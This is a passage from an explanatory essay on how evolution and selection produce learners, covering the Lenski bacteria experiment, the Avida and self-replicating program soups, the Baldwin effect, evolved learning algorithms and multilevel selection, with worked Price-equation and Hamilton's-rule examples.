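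The new ability also changed the environment. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes how bacteria that could not eat citrate survived beside the citrate eaters for more than 10,000 generations, living on glucose and on molecules the citrate eaters released, before they died out. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* mentions another flask in which two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, which nobody expected in such a simple environment. Even a flask of sugar solution can come to support more than one way of living, because the organisms create some of the variety themselves.

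The experiment shows that selection can keep producing improvements for decades in a constant environment, and that an improvement can depend on changes that occurred thousands of generations earlier. It is not evidence about how easily brains evolve, because *E. coli* is a single cell, its flask contains nothing worth learning about, and a large, slow-growing body would be outcompeted each day by faster-growing cells.

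### Stepping stones in Avida

To test whether a complex trait needs simpler ones to come first, researchers could remove the benefits of the simpler ones and start evolution again. Nobody can do this with bacteria, but it is easy in a computer. Avida is a virtual world in which the organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space. Its users start it with a hand-written self-copying program and can give extra running time to organisms that perform particular calculations.

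In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The organisms had only one logical instruction, NAND, and needed at least five NAND operations to build EQU. The shortest program the experimenters could write for EQU used 19 instructions. With 26 kinds of instruction, the chance of getting one particular sequence of 19 at random is about one in 8 × 10^26, though many other sequences would also work.

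The experimenters rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. The simplest doubled an organism's running speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU by 32. After about 16,000 generations, EQU had evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded EQU alone, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

Grimmer counts the study among the landmark discoveries of digital evolution. It is an experimental version of the contrast between counting ones and finding a needle in a haystack, in which the organisms, mutations and target were the same and only the partial rewards differed. No particular stepping stone was essential, since EQU still evolved in some populations when the experimenters removed the rewards for any one or two of the simpler functions.

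In one lineage that the experimenters traced mutation by mutation, the mutation just before EQU cut fitness by more than half because it broke a simpler function. The next mutation produced EQU, which depended on the harmful one. This is the valley crossing described earlier, in which a second mutation arises before the carriers of the first die out.

Unlike the weasel program, Avida gave no credit for resembling the final answer. An organism that computed the logical function AND was rewarded for that ability itself. But the experimenters chose to reward AND, and they made the reward double as the functions got harder. In nature, a harder function brings more offspring only if it is more useful. The study therefore shows that blind selection can build something complex when the intermediate steps are rewarded, but not whether the world rewards the intermediate steps to intelligence.

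Avida has come a little closer to behaviour since then. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved organisms that followed a trail and remembered the direction of their last turn, so that they could repeat it when signalled. Here too the experimenters designed the trail, the signals and the reward. The organisms' memory served one task, which is much less than the ability to learn new ones.

### Copying that starts by itself

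Avida begins with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs could arise from random ones. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Of the 256 possible byte values, ten were instructions in a tiny programming language, and nearly all the others did nothing. The computer never scored or rewarded the programs. In each round, it paired them at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result, and cut it in half again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran.

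In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the experimenters switched off random mutation. To check for self-copying programs that were present from the start, they ran the soup for only 128 rounds and saw a takeover in 3 of 1,000 runs. They concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite one another, rather than because of lucky starting programs or mutations.

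A follow-up from the same Google team mostly reverses that conclusion. In 2024 the team could detect replicators only after they had taken over, when the soup became easy to compress. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested each program directly by pairing it with random partners and checking whether most of its bytes survived five rounds of copying. This let them compare the original soup with methods in which programs never interact.

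| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 made more common | 94,000 |
| Mutating 1% of bytes, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutating 0.5% of bytes, with the tuned mix from the fourth row | 1.9 million |

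Interaction in the soup beats untuned chance by a factor of about 6 or 90, depending on the comparison, but loses to chance with a better mix of bytes. Tuning the mix uses some human knowledge. For example, each program is 64 bytes long, so a program that contains the number 64 can more easily write to the matching position in its partner. But making half the bytes instructions takes very little insight, and chance with that change alone beats the soup by a factor of eleven.

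This is to be expected of a first replicator, because natural selection acts only on things that already make copies and so can't help produce the first one. Odds of one in 29 million are equivalent to about 25 bits, and a computer can make enough random attempts to overcome them in minutes. Interaction becomes essential afterwards, since a replicator can spread only by overwriting its neighbours. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the programs from assembling long pieces of code out of shorter copied ones. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

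How likely a first replicator is to appear depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that in a version of the language Forth, in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. They also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction that can in principle compute anything. Their shortest hand-written replicator in a modified version was 25 bytes long, and the chance of writing exactly those bytes at random is 1 in 2^200. No replicator appeared in billions of executions, although one they planted often took over. They suspect that length is a major part of the explanation but not all of it.

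Some soups kept evolving after replicators took over. In soups that used the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, the first replicators copied themselves in a roundabout way. Later ones displaced them by using the processor's built-in instruction for copying blocks of memory. These improvements were all in copying. Computational Life shows that evolution can start without anyone designing a replicator or a reward, but none of the programs it describes has begun to solve problems about a world outside its own code.

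### Why artificial evolution levels off

Nearly every artificial world so far has produced new things early on, then variations on them. The classic case is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He started it with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved ways to exploit the parasites. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also mentions symbiosis in Tierra. Ray hoped for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. He later spread Tierra over a network of computers to give it a larger and more varied world, but it did not produce such a burst.

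Researchers have had trouble measuring "open-ended" evolution, which never runs out of novelty. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed tracking how long each gene or other component stays in use, and comparing this with a shadow population in which births and deaths are random. If components that outlast the shadow's keep appearing without limit, the evolution counts as unbounded. The fossil record passed their test, but the artificial worlds they tried did not. Alastair Channon's Geb, a simple world of creatures controlled by small neural networks, later passed too. The creatures' modest behaviour suggests that the test was too easy, rather than that Geb was open-ended. Emily Dolson and colleagues have since proposed measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately, since a system can have one without the others.

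The measure in *Computational Life*, "high-order entropy", has a similar weakness. It subtracts the compressed size of the soup, per byte, from the randomness of the individual bytes. Pure noise rightly scores about zero, but a soup containing only copies of one 64-byte program can score up to 6 bits per byte, whether or not that program does anything interesting. The measure is good at detecting a takeover but of little use for judging whether complexity keeps growing. The bacteria's rising fitness has the same limitation, since a population can keep growing faster without ever doing anything new.

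One explanation for the levelling-off is that nothing favours complexity for its own sake. It lasts only where its benefits outweigh its disadvantages. In Tierra, shorter programs take less time to copy, and replicators of only 22 instructions evolved from the 80-instruction ancestor. In one of the Forth worlds, very short replicators tended to be the most stable. The bacteria that lost their ribose genes are an example from living organisms.

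The worlds may also be too simple. Once an Avida organism performs all nine rewarded functions, more computing time can only make it perform them more efficiently. One remedy may be for organisms to create new opportunities for one another, as the citrate eaters did when their waste became another lineage's food. Some designs for AI-generating algorithms, which try to evolve learning systems automatically, apply this idea by letting the problems evolve along with the solvers. But interaction alone is not enough, since Tierra's organisms formed one another's environment from the beginning and evolution there still levelled off.

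Others blame the encoding, meaning how a change in the code alters what the organism does. Most random changes to an ordinary computer program break it, while many mutations in living things have mild effects. The difference between SUBLEQ and Forth shows that encoding can decide whether evolution starts, and it could also decide how far evolution goes. Knierim and colleagues believe biology gains a great deal from recombination, and that nobody has yet found a good computational version of it. If so, existing digital worlds lack one of the main things that speed up natural evolution.

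The remaining possibility is that the runs were too short or the populations too small. If Lenski's experiment had ended at 30,000 generations, it would have shown twelve populations slowly getting better at eating glucose, and no citrate eaters. An Avida run in the 2003 study involved about 60 million organisms, fewer than one of Lenski's flasks produces in a day. All twelve flasks together have produced about 10^14 cells since 1988, while the bacteria on Earth produce roughly 10^30 every year.

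More computation is unlikely to be enough. It would not give Avida a tenth function to reward, or make a longer replicator copy faster in Tierra. Simple worlds and missing selection pressure are stronger explanations because they account for why particular systems stopped where they did. But all four explanations can be true at once, and no one has run a rich world with a good encoding at anything near the scale of nature. The failure of these experiments to produce intelligence is therefore weak evidence that blind selection needs more than time and variety to find it.

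## How does a slow outer loop produce a fast learner?

Natural selection, the outer loop, has no foresight, but it has produced brains that have it. It selects brains by how many offspring their owners leave, and that result takes a lifetime to arrive. The inner loop is learning, which happens inside the brain and can use whatever the animal sees, feels and remembers from one second to the next.

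An outer loop can produce a learner without any information about what the learner will have to learn. Suppose food lies in the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze and occasionally switches sides. A neural network that always turns left finds it about half the time. A network that stores its recent failures in memory, and changes sides after a few of them, does much better. A training procedure that keeps the networks that find the most food will come to favour networks with this kind of memory, even though the procedure has no information about where the food will be next. After that, the network's weights can stay fixed, and it will still adapt to a switch within a few tries because only its memory has to change.

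### Why the inner loop is faster

The maze comes from *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen. He explains the difference in speed by credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many decisions caused a result. If a business owner's only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt, the owner makes millions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them together. If the firm fails, the cause could be the accountant, the location or a war abroad. The only general remedy is to run many different firms and see which survive, as evolution does with organisms.

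Some computer programs learn in the same way. An evolution strategy can train a neural network to play Atari video games by making thousands of slightly different copies of it and letting each one play. It then shifts the original toward the copies that scored best, without identifying which of their actions helped.

Policy-gradient methods use the network's own equations to calculate how each weight should change. In an example Branwen takes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a network plays 100 games of Pong with 200 decisions in each, and wins 12 of them. The program adjusts the weights to make all 2,400 decisions from the won games slightly more likely and all 17,600 from the lost games slightly less likely. This penalises many good moves that were followed by a mistake. But good moves turn up in wins more often than bad ones do, so the errors average out over thousands of games.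 Karpathy's network needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than its computer opponent. More refined methods of this type need a third to a tenth as much play as the evolution strategy.

PILCO, a model-based planning program, learns a statistical model of its environment and tries out plans inside it. This lets it trace how changing one parameter would alter an action, the situation that follows and the eventual reward. It can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, while policy-gradient methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. However, PILCO needs so much computation that it is impractical for tasks much more complicated than balancing the pole.

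Each of these improvements extracts more information from a trial but requires more machinery, such as a network with known equations or a model of the world. Selection requires only things that copy themselves, so it could come first and produce that machinery, even though it is the slowest of the methods.

### When the inner goal is wrong

An animal can't learn from its number of grandchildren, because that feedback arrives too late. It has to pursue stand-ins such as food, warmth and the avoidance of pain. Branwen's main argument is that a fast learner with stand-in goals needs a slow process as a backstop. The stand-ins provide plenty of feedback but may mislead the animal. Selection acts on reproduction itself, which provides very little feedback, so lineages with misleading stand-ins eventually lose out to others.

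Branwen thinks pain brings a similar check into a single lifetime. Engineers once made gloves and socks that warned people without a sense of pain, such as leprosy patients, when they were about to injure themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. When the engineers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. Branwen concludes that pain has to be hard to override because it protects the body from the brain's bad plans. This is a plausible explanation of why pain hurts, though chronic pain shows that the check can go badly wrong.

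The outer loop is a limited backstop. When an individual has harmful goals, other individuals' descendants replace its own over many generations, but the outer loop doesn't correct the individual itself. If the harm comes late in life, after the children have grown up, there may be almost no selection against it. A mistake that kills every lineage at once leaves nothing to select from. The outer loop also corrects goals only toward its own criterion, which in evolution is reproduction and not the animal's welfare. Branwen also applies the argument to firms and cultures, but these copy themselves much less faithfully than organisms do.

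### How learning can guide evolution

The inner loop can also influence the outer one, because an ability to learn changes which genes are worth having. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme problem. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. Only one of the 2^20 settings, about a million, is of any use.

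A gene can be right, wrong or undecided. An undecided gene leaves a switch that the organism can set during its life. Each organism guesses the settings of all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the right combination. Its offspring inherit the undecided genes but not the settings it found. The population has 1,000 members, and at the start a quarter of the genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are undecided.

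An organism that succeeds on guess number g has, in the notation of Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*,

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000)

An organism born with all 20 genes right has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. If there are no wrong genes, average fitness depends on how many are undecided:

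| Undecided genes (the others are right) | Chance of success per guess | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1. With learning, fitness rises gradually towards the solution. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, but any that learn the answer early have many more offspring than the rest. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the population learned to solve the problem well within 50 generations, using fewer than 50,000 organisms, although there are a million possible settings. Evolution never solved it in their simulations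 without learning.

If selection then replaces the undecided genes with correct ones, a skill that ancestors had to learn becomes innate. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. It resembles Lamarck's idea that parents pass on what they have acquired, but nothing an organism learns enters its genes. Hinton and Nowlan point out that Lamarckian inheritance would be very hard to arrange, because the body would have to work backwards from a useful change in the brain to the genetic changes that would have produced it.

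Learning still requires a search through the possible settings. With 1,000 organisms making 1,000 guesses each, the population can test a million settings per generation, about as many as there are. Learning helps because a guess takes far fewer resources than a life. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, note that the number of guesses must grow like 2^(L/2), where L is the number of genes. For 100 genes, that is about 10^15 guesses per organism. Random guessing therefore slows the exponential growth but doesn't remove it. A cleverer learner could do better on a problem that gives credit for partial success.

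### Was learning necessary?

Hinton and Nowlan argued that a perfect genotype could not spread without learning, because mating would break it up too quickly. Santos and colleagues showed that this is wrong. In the model, a child takes its genes from one parent up to a random cut and from the other parent after it. Suppose the perfect organism supplies the first part and a random partner, whose genes are each right half the time, supplies the rest. The partner's part is right with probability 1/2 if it is one gene long, 1/4 if it is two, and so on. Over the 19 possible cuts, these probabilities add up to almost 1, so they average about 1/19. A perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it leaves about 20/19 perfect offspring by supplying the first part and about as many by supplying the second. Once a perfect organism appears, the number of perfect organisms therefore roughly doubles each generation.

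In simulations of 1,000 organisms that could not learn, the perfect genotype took over in about 17% of runs. With about 10,000 organisms, it took over in almost every run.

However, half of the genes in those simulations were right at the start. Fontanari and Santos later started with a quarter right, as Hinton and Nowlan had done. They estimated the chance of success at about one in ten million without learning and 17% with it. Neither starting point is clearly fairer, because an undecided gene in an organism that can't learn could be treated either as useless or as a coin toss settled at birth. So learning makes an enormous difference when the right genes are rare at the start, and may make none when they are common.

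The later paper also argues that the original simulation did not show the Baldwin effect at all. The wrong genes disappeared, but many undecided ones remained, so individuals had become good at learning the answer but were not born with it. The undecided genes remained because selection hardly favours replacing the last one, which raises average fitness only from 19.96 to 20, as the table shows. In one run that Fontanari and Santos describe, every individual had the undecided version of one gene by generation 91. The model has no mutation, so a fully innate solution was then impossible. The solution did become innate in 17% of runs, after about 2,000 generations.

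About 256 guesses per organism would have worked better than 1,000, since very easy learning hides the difference between good genes and adequate ones. But selection has no foresight, so it cannot tune the number of guesses to this value. An organism gains nothing from a style of learning that would make its distant descendants' skills innate.

The model also assumes that an organism can recognise success. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability has to evolve first, and that the effect matters little if real landscapes already have gentle slopes. Some cognitive scientists have used the effect to explain the origin of language and the mind, but Santos and colleagues found no clear evidence of it in nature and asked for plausible case histories. The simulation is best treated as proof that the effect is possible. Even so, it weakens calculations that assume a flat landscape, such as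 the estimate of 10^65 steps to a new gene, when the trait is a behaviour that animals can partly learn.

### A genome too small for the brain

The outer loop cannot specify the human brain's connections one by one, because the genome is too small to list them. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the size of such a list with that of the genome. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so a full list would take at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome holds about 6 billion bits, so it would be roughly 600,000 times too small even if all of it described the brain.

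The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room to specify every connection between its 302 neurons. A complete table of the connections needs only about 90,000 bits, and the genome could hold 200 million. The wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A mammal's genome is too small to hold such a table for its brain, so it has to contain rules instead. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes few bits and can wire up a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may be useful, because general rules are more likely than long lists to suit new situations.

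He also argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrows. If two species end up equally capable, but one is born with 98% of its adult ability and the other with 50%, the first has an advantage. Learning is worthwhile when conditions vary within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

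The arithmetic shows that something other than a list determines the connections. That could be compact rules, chance or learning, so the arithmetic alone doesn't support the claim about innate behaviour. The evidence for that claim comes from the spiders and the mice. Zador notes that humans are an outlier and spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short set of rules can specify a network that does something useful. They used two neural networks, a large one that does a task and a small one that serves as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting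 weights, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle.

| Task | Compression | Performance before any training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for a fully trained network) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for a fully trained network) |
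| The video game BeamRider | About 3,500-fold | Close to that of a trained network |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers work nearly as well as 636,010. Compression also reduced bad habits. A simulated cheetah that learned to run from scratch often ended up moving oddly, such as by sliding on its back. After roughly fivefold compression, it ran normally from the start and adapted faster when the experimenters made gravity 50% stronger.

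The compressed photograph network started at a higher level but learned no faster from there. The benefit for new tasks was also mixed. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning of clothing types. One trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, using 92 times fewer values.

These results show that compact rules for useful networks exist, but they don't show that blind selection could find them. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent in both loops. They also transferred what the large network learned directly into the genome, which they acknowledge is Lamarckian. Their best compression is far below the factor of 600,000 for the human brain, although larger networks may well be easier to compress.

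Breeding from the weights a network had before training removes the Lamarckian step. In one such simulation, each network trains for a while by gradient descent, and its score after training decides whether it breeds. Its offspring inherit slightly mutated copies of its original weights. The task was to match plants and animals with their attributes. A network without this ancestry needed 1,597 passes through the data to learn the task, while one with 4,000 generations of ancestors needed 148. Yet the evolved network performed no better before training. Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse, a head start without faster learning, when their outer loop targeted performance before learning instead of after it.

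Evolving the faster learner took a lot of training. Each generation trained for 100 passes, so a single line of descent used 400,000 passes to save about 1,450 each time the evolved network is used. This reduces total training only if someone reuses the network at least 276 times, or far more often if we also count the passes used by relatives that didn't breed. The simulation also tested the network on the task it had evolved for, so it is not evidence of a general ability to learn.

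### Evolving goals and learning rules

Outer loops have had more impressive results when people supplied more of the structure. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. The agents saw only the screen and their game points. The real goal was to win, but the result of a match provides only one bit of feedback for thousands of actions. Each agent therefore had its own inner rewards, which assigned a value to events such as capturing a flag. The inner loop trained the agent to collect these rewards. The outer loop replaced agents that lost too often with copies of better ones, and mutated the copies' inner rewards, learning rate and a few other settings.

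An agent trained on wins alone learned nothing. An agent trained on hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players. The agents with evolved rewards beat strong players on maps new to both sides, and a pair of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Even after twelve hours of practice, two professional game testers won only 25% of games against a fixed pair of agents. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, but they still won more often than humans when the experimenters reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level.

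This is a testable version of Branwen's backstop. Points are informative, but an agent could collect many and still lose. Selection on wins removes the rewards that lead agents to do so. The case is favourable because the 30 agents played many thousands of matches and a copied agent kept everything the original had learned.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave the outer loop much more to discover. Each program had three parts, all initially empty, for setting up the memory, making predictions and learning from the correct answers. Mutations inserted, removed or changed instructions from a list of 65 mathematical operations, most of them familiar from school. The experimenters deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. The computer repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a mutation, and deleted the oldest program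 in the population.

Even on a trivial task, good algorithms can be as rare as one in 10^12, too rare for random search to find. Evolution nevertheless found a two-layer neural network that trains itself by gradient descent, so a blind outer loop had reinvented the most important method that people use instead of blind search. On tasks made from small photographs, the evolved programs later outperformed a simple hand-designed network. When data were scarce, evolution produced something like dropout, a standard technique that adds random noise to stop a network from memorising its examples.

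Speed was essential. Each processor core tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, and a typical experiment used hundreds of cores for five days, for a total of roughly 10^11 to 10^12 tests. In the first experiment, randomly generated neural networks produced the correct answers, so a neural network was a natural solution.

The strongest learning rule an outer loop has produced so far is probably the one that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025. Their system used the experience of many agents in many games to adjust the rule by which agents update their behaviour and predictions. The resulting rule outperformed all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it also did well on games that weren't used to discover it. Unlike blind evolution, this outer loop calculates how a change in the rule would affect the agents' later rewards and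 follows that gradient.

| Experiment | What people supplied | What the outer loop found |
|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | The network, including its memory, the learning algorithm and the events that earn points | The value of each event and several settings |
| Real and colleagues | 65 operations, three-part programs and tasks with correct answers | The model and its learning algorithm |
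| Oh and colleagues | The networks, gradient descent, the games and the general form of the rule | The details of the learning rule |
| Networks bred from untrained weights | The network, gradient descent and the task | The starting weights |

In every row, people also chose the tasks and the measure of success, so none of the experiments required the algorithm to discover an environment worth learning about.

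### AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed automating all of this. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two ways of building general AI. On the manual path, researchers invent the components of intelligence, perhaps dozens or hundreds of them, one at a time and then have to combine them. On the other path, an AI-generating algorithm would discover as much as possible by itself. Its three "pillars" would be learning the design of the network, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which to learn.

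Clune's argument relies partly on history. Programmers first tried to write computer vision by hand. Then they hand-designed features, such as edge detectors, and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks that learned everything from the images did better than both. Clune expected learned designs to overtake hand-made ones for learning systems too, and in 2019 a network found by automated search held the record on ImageNet, a leading test of image recognition. He also says that letting a search design the learner is the only approach known to work, since evolution produced the human mind. This shows that the approach can work in principle, but not that it is feasible, as Clune recognises when he writes that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation".

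Clune thought that an AI-generating algorithm would probably reach general AI before the manual path did. So far events have gone against this. The leading systems of 2026 descend from the transformer, a network design that people invented, and they learn by gradient descent, mostly from text that people wrote. The manual path has also needed fewer separate components than Clune's long list suggested, because large networks learned many abilities that he thought might need their own parts. This supports his view that learning tends to replace hand design, but the replacement happened more inside the network than in the choice of network or learning algorithm.

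Of the three pillars, the learning algorithm has had the clearest success: the rule found by Oh and colleagues. Clune expected the environments to be the hardest, and the history of artificial life suggests that he was right. Avida's organisms, for example, ran out of rewarded functions after nine. An outer loop favours a general learner only if its world keeps presenting problems that fixed habits can't solve, and nobody has yet built a generator that produces such problems indefinitely.

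## What does selection between groups add?

An outer loop can select groups as well as individuals. Herds, colonies, tribes and companies differ in how well they do, and if the successful ones grow or multiply, their members' traits become more common. Biologists call this group selection. It matters mainly because selection among individuals works against altruism. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) defines altruism in the usual way, as behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another individual's. The selfish population described earlier ended up with half the fitness of a population of cooperators. Some biologists think that selection between groups often prevents such outcomes, and a few credit it with much of what makes humans unusual.

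### The two-level Price equation

Suppose a species lives in two groups of 100. Altruists make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Each individual's fitness is 1 plus twice the altruists' share of its group, minus 0.2 if the individual is an altruist.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of an altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
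| Fitness of a selfish member | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Altruists in the next generation | 192 of 244 (78.7%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises overall from 50% to 56.8%, because the group with more altruists leaves many more offspring.

The Price equation can separate the two effects. Frank first applies it to the groups, treating each as if it were an individual. The transmission term then contains the change inside each group, and he applies the equation again to that. If offspring match their parents exactly, the result is

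change in mean = Cov(w_g, z_g) + average of Cov(w_ig, z_ig)

Here w_g and z_g are the average relative fitness and average trait of group g, and w_ig and z_ig are the relative fitness and trait of individual i in that group. Larger groups get more weight, as *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) specifies when it applies the equation to simulated societies that manage a shared resource.

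In the example, average fitness is 1.9, so the groups' relative fitnesses are 1.284 and 0.716. Their altruist shares are 0.3 above and below the average, so the first term is 0.284 × 0.3 = +0.085. Inside each group, the covariance is −(0.2/1.9) × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.017. The sum is 0.068, which is the rise in the altruist share from 50% to 56.8%.

If both groups start with 50% altruists, the first term is zero and altruists fall to 47.4%. Altruists break even only if the groups start at least as far apart as 66% and 34% altruists.

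Differences between groups also have to last. If the two groups never mix, altruists reach about 70% of the total after five generations and then decline. By that time 96% of the species belongs to the first group, where the altruists' share is still falling. If everyone mixes and forms new groups of 100 at random, the groups are nearly alike. Each altruist provides a total benefit of 2, spread over the n members of its group, so it gets back 2/n itself. In random groups, altruism spreads only if 2/n is more than the 0.2 it gives up by helping, which means fewer than ten members, and in groups that small the altruist gains from helping. Behaviour that is a net loss to the altruist can spread only if something, such as kinship or a lack of migration, keeps altruists together.

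### How biologists came to reject group selection, and how it came back

In 1962 the biologist Vero Wynne-Edwards published a book claiming that animal populations evolve to avoid using up their resources. He interpreted many kinds of social behaviour as ways of regulating population size. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 4*, he knew that less restrained members could gain an advantage within their group, but he thought that selection between groups would easily outweigh it.

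The American biologist George Williams replied in 1966 that selection among individuals explains most of these cases. A bird may lay four eggs instead of eight because it can feed only four chicks. The smaller clutch maximises the number of young the bird itself raises, though it also looks like restraint for the good of the species.

Two years earlier, Maynard Smith's *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964) had offered a simple model of when restraint could evolve. As Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8* describes it, a single fertilised female mouse colonises each haystack. Her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave, mate at random and colonise new haystacks. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones within a haystack, but haystacks of docile mice produce more mice in total.

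Each haystack starts with four copies of the relevant gene, because the founding female has two and her mate contributes another two. In Maynard Smith's model, a single aggressive copy among the four is enough to eliminate the docile version from the haystack before the mice leave. If a fraction q of all the genes are docile, only q⁴ of the haystacks stay docile. For the docile gene to hold its own, these haystacks have to outproduce the others by a factor of

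(1 + q + q² + q³) / q³

The factor is over 1,000 at q = 0.1, so a rare docile gene has no realistic chance. It falls to 15 at q = 0.5, but is still more than 4 when nearly every mouse is docile.

*Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* objects that this assumption makes the docile gene as disadvantageous within groups as possible. The objection is fair, but less extreme models also require restrictive conditions. In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups do twice as well as purely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants replace 20% of those that die. Altruists survive alongside selfish individuals under these conditions, but they disappear if the groups have 50 members or if the reduction in fitness is 6%.

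The revival began in the 1970s with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who later worked with the philosopher Elliott Sober. In their view, a group is any set of individuals that affect one another's fitness, even if it lasts for only part of a lifetime. This definition makes group selection much more common than it was in Wynne-Edwards's account, partly because it includes cases that other biologists explain by kinship.

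Maynard Smith had tried to keep the two apart. In an interview on Web of Stories, he recalls a long talk in Oxford at which he and three colleagues agreed that Wynne-Edwards was wrong and W. D. Hamilton was right. They invented the term "kin selection" for Hamilton's idea. According to Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others and r is their relatedness to the helper. Birch and Okasha (2015) trace the intuition to a joke of Haldane's, that he would give his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

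Hamilton's rule gives the same answer as the two-level Price equation in the example above, though it divides the effects of altruism into the altruist's loss and the recipients' gain rather than by level of selection. The relatedness r is the fraction of the total variance in altruism that lies between the groups, which is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. With b = 2 and c = 0.2, rb − c is 0.52. Multiplying by the total variance of 0.25 and dividing by the average fitness of 1.9 gives 0.068 again.

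Many biologists conclude that the dispute between kin and group selection is only about how to account for the same evolutionary change. *Price's equation made clear* describes it as a fierce debate "largely over nothing". David Sloan Wilson and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson accept that the two are connected, but argue in Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* that kin selection is a special case of group selection, because kinship matters by making groups more different from one another.

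van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, denies that the two are equivalent. He argues that some group selection is not kin selection, and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change. One can see how with an invented example in which costs and benefits do not simply add up. Pairs of animals have a relatedness of 1/4. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 1, and if both cooperate, each gets an extra 2. The rule predicts that cooperation will decline, since 1/4 × 1 is less than 1. This is correct while cooperators are rare. But when 90% of animals cooperate, a cooperator gains 1.78 on average and a non-cooperator only 0.68, so cooperation spreads.

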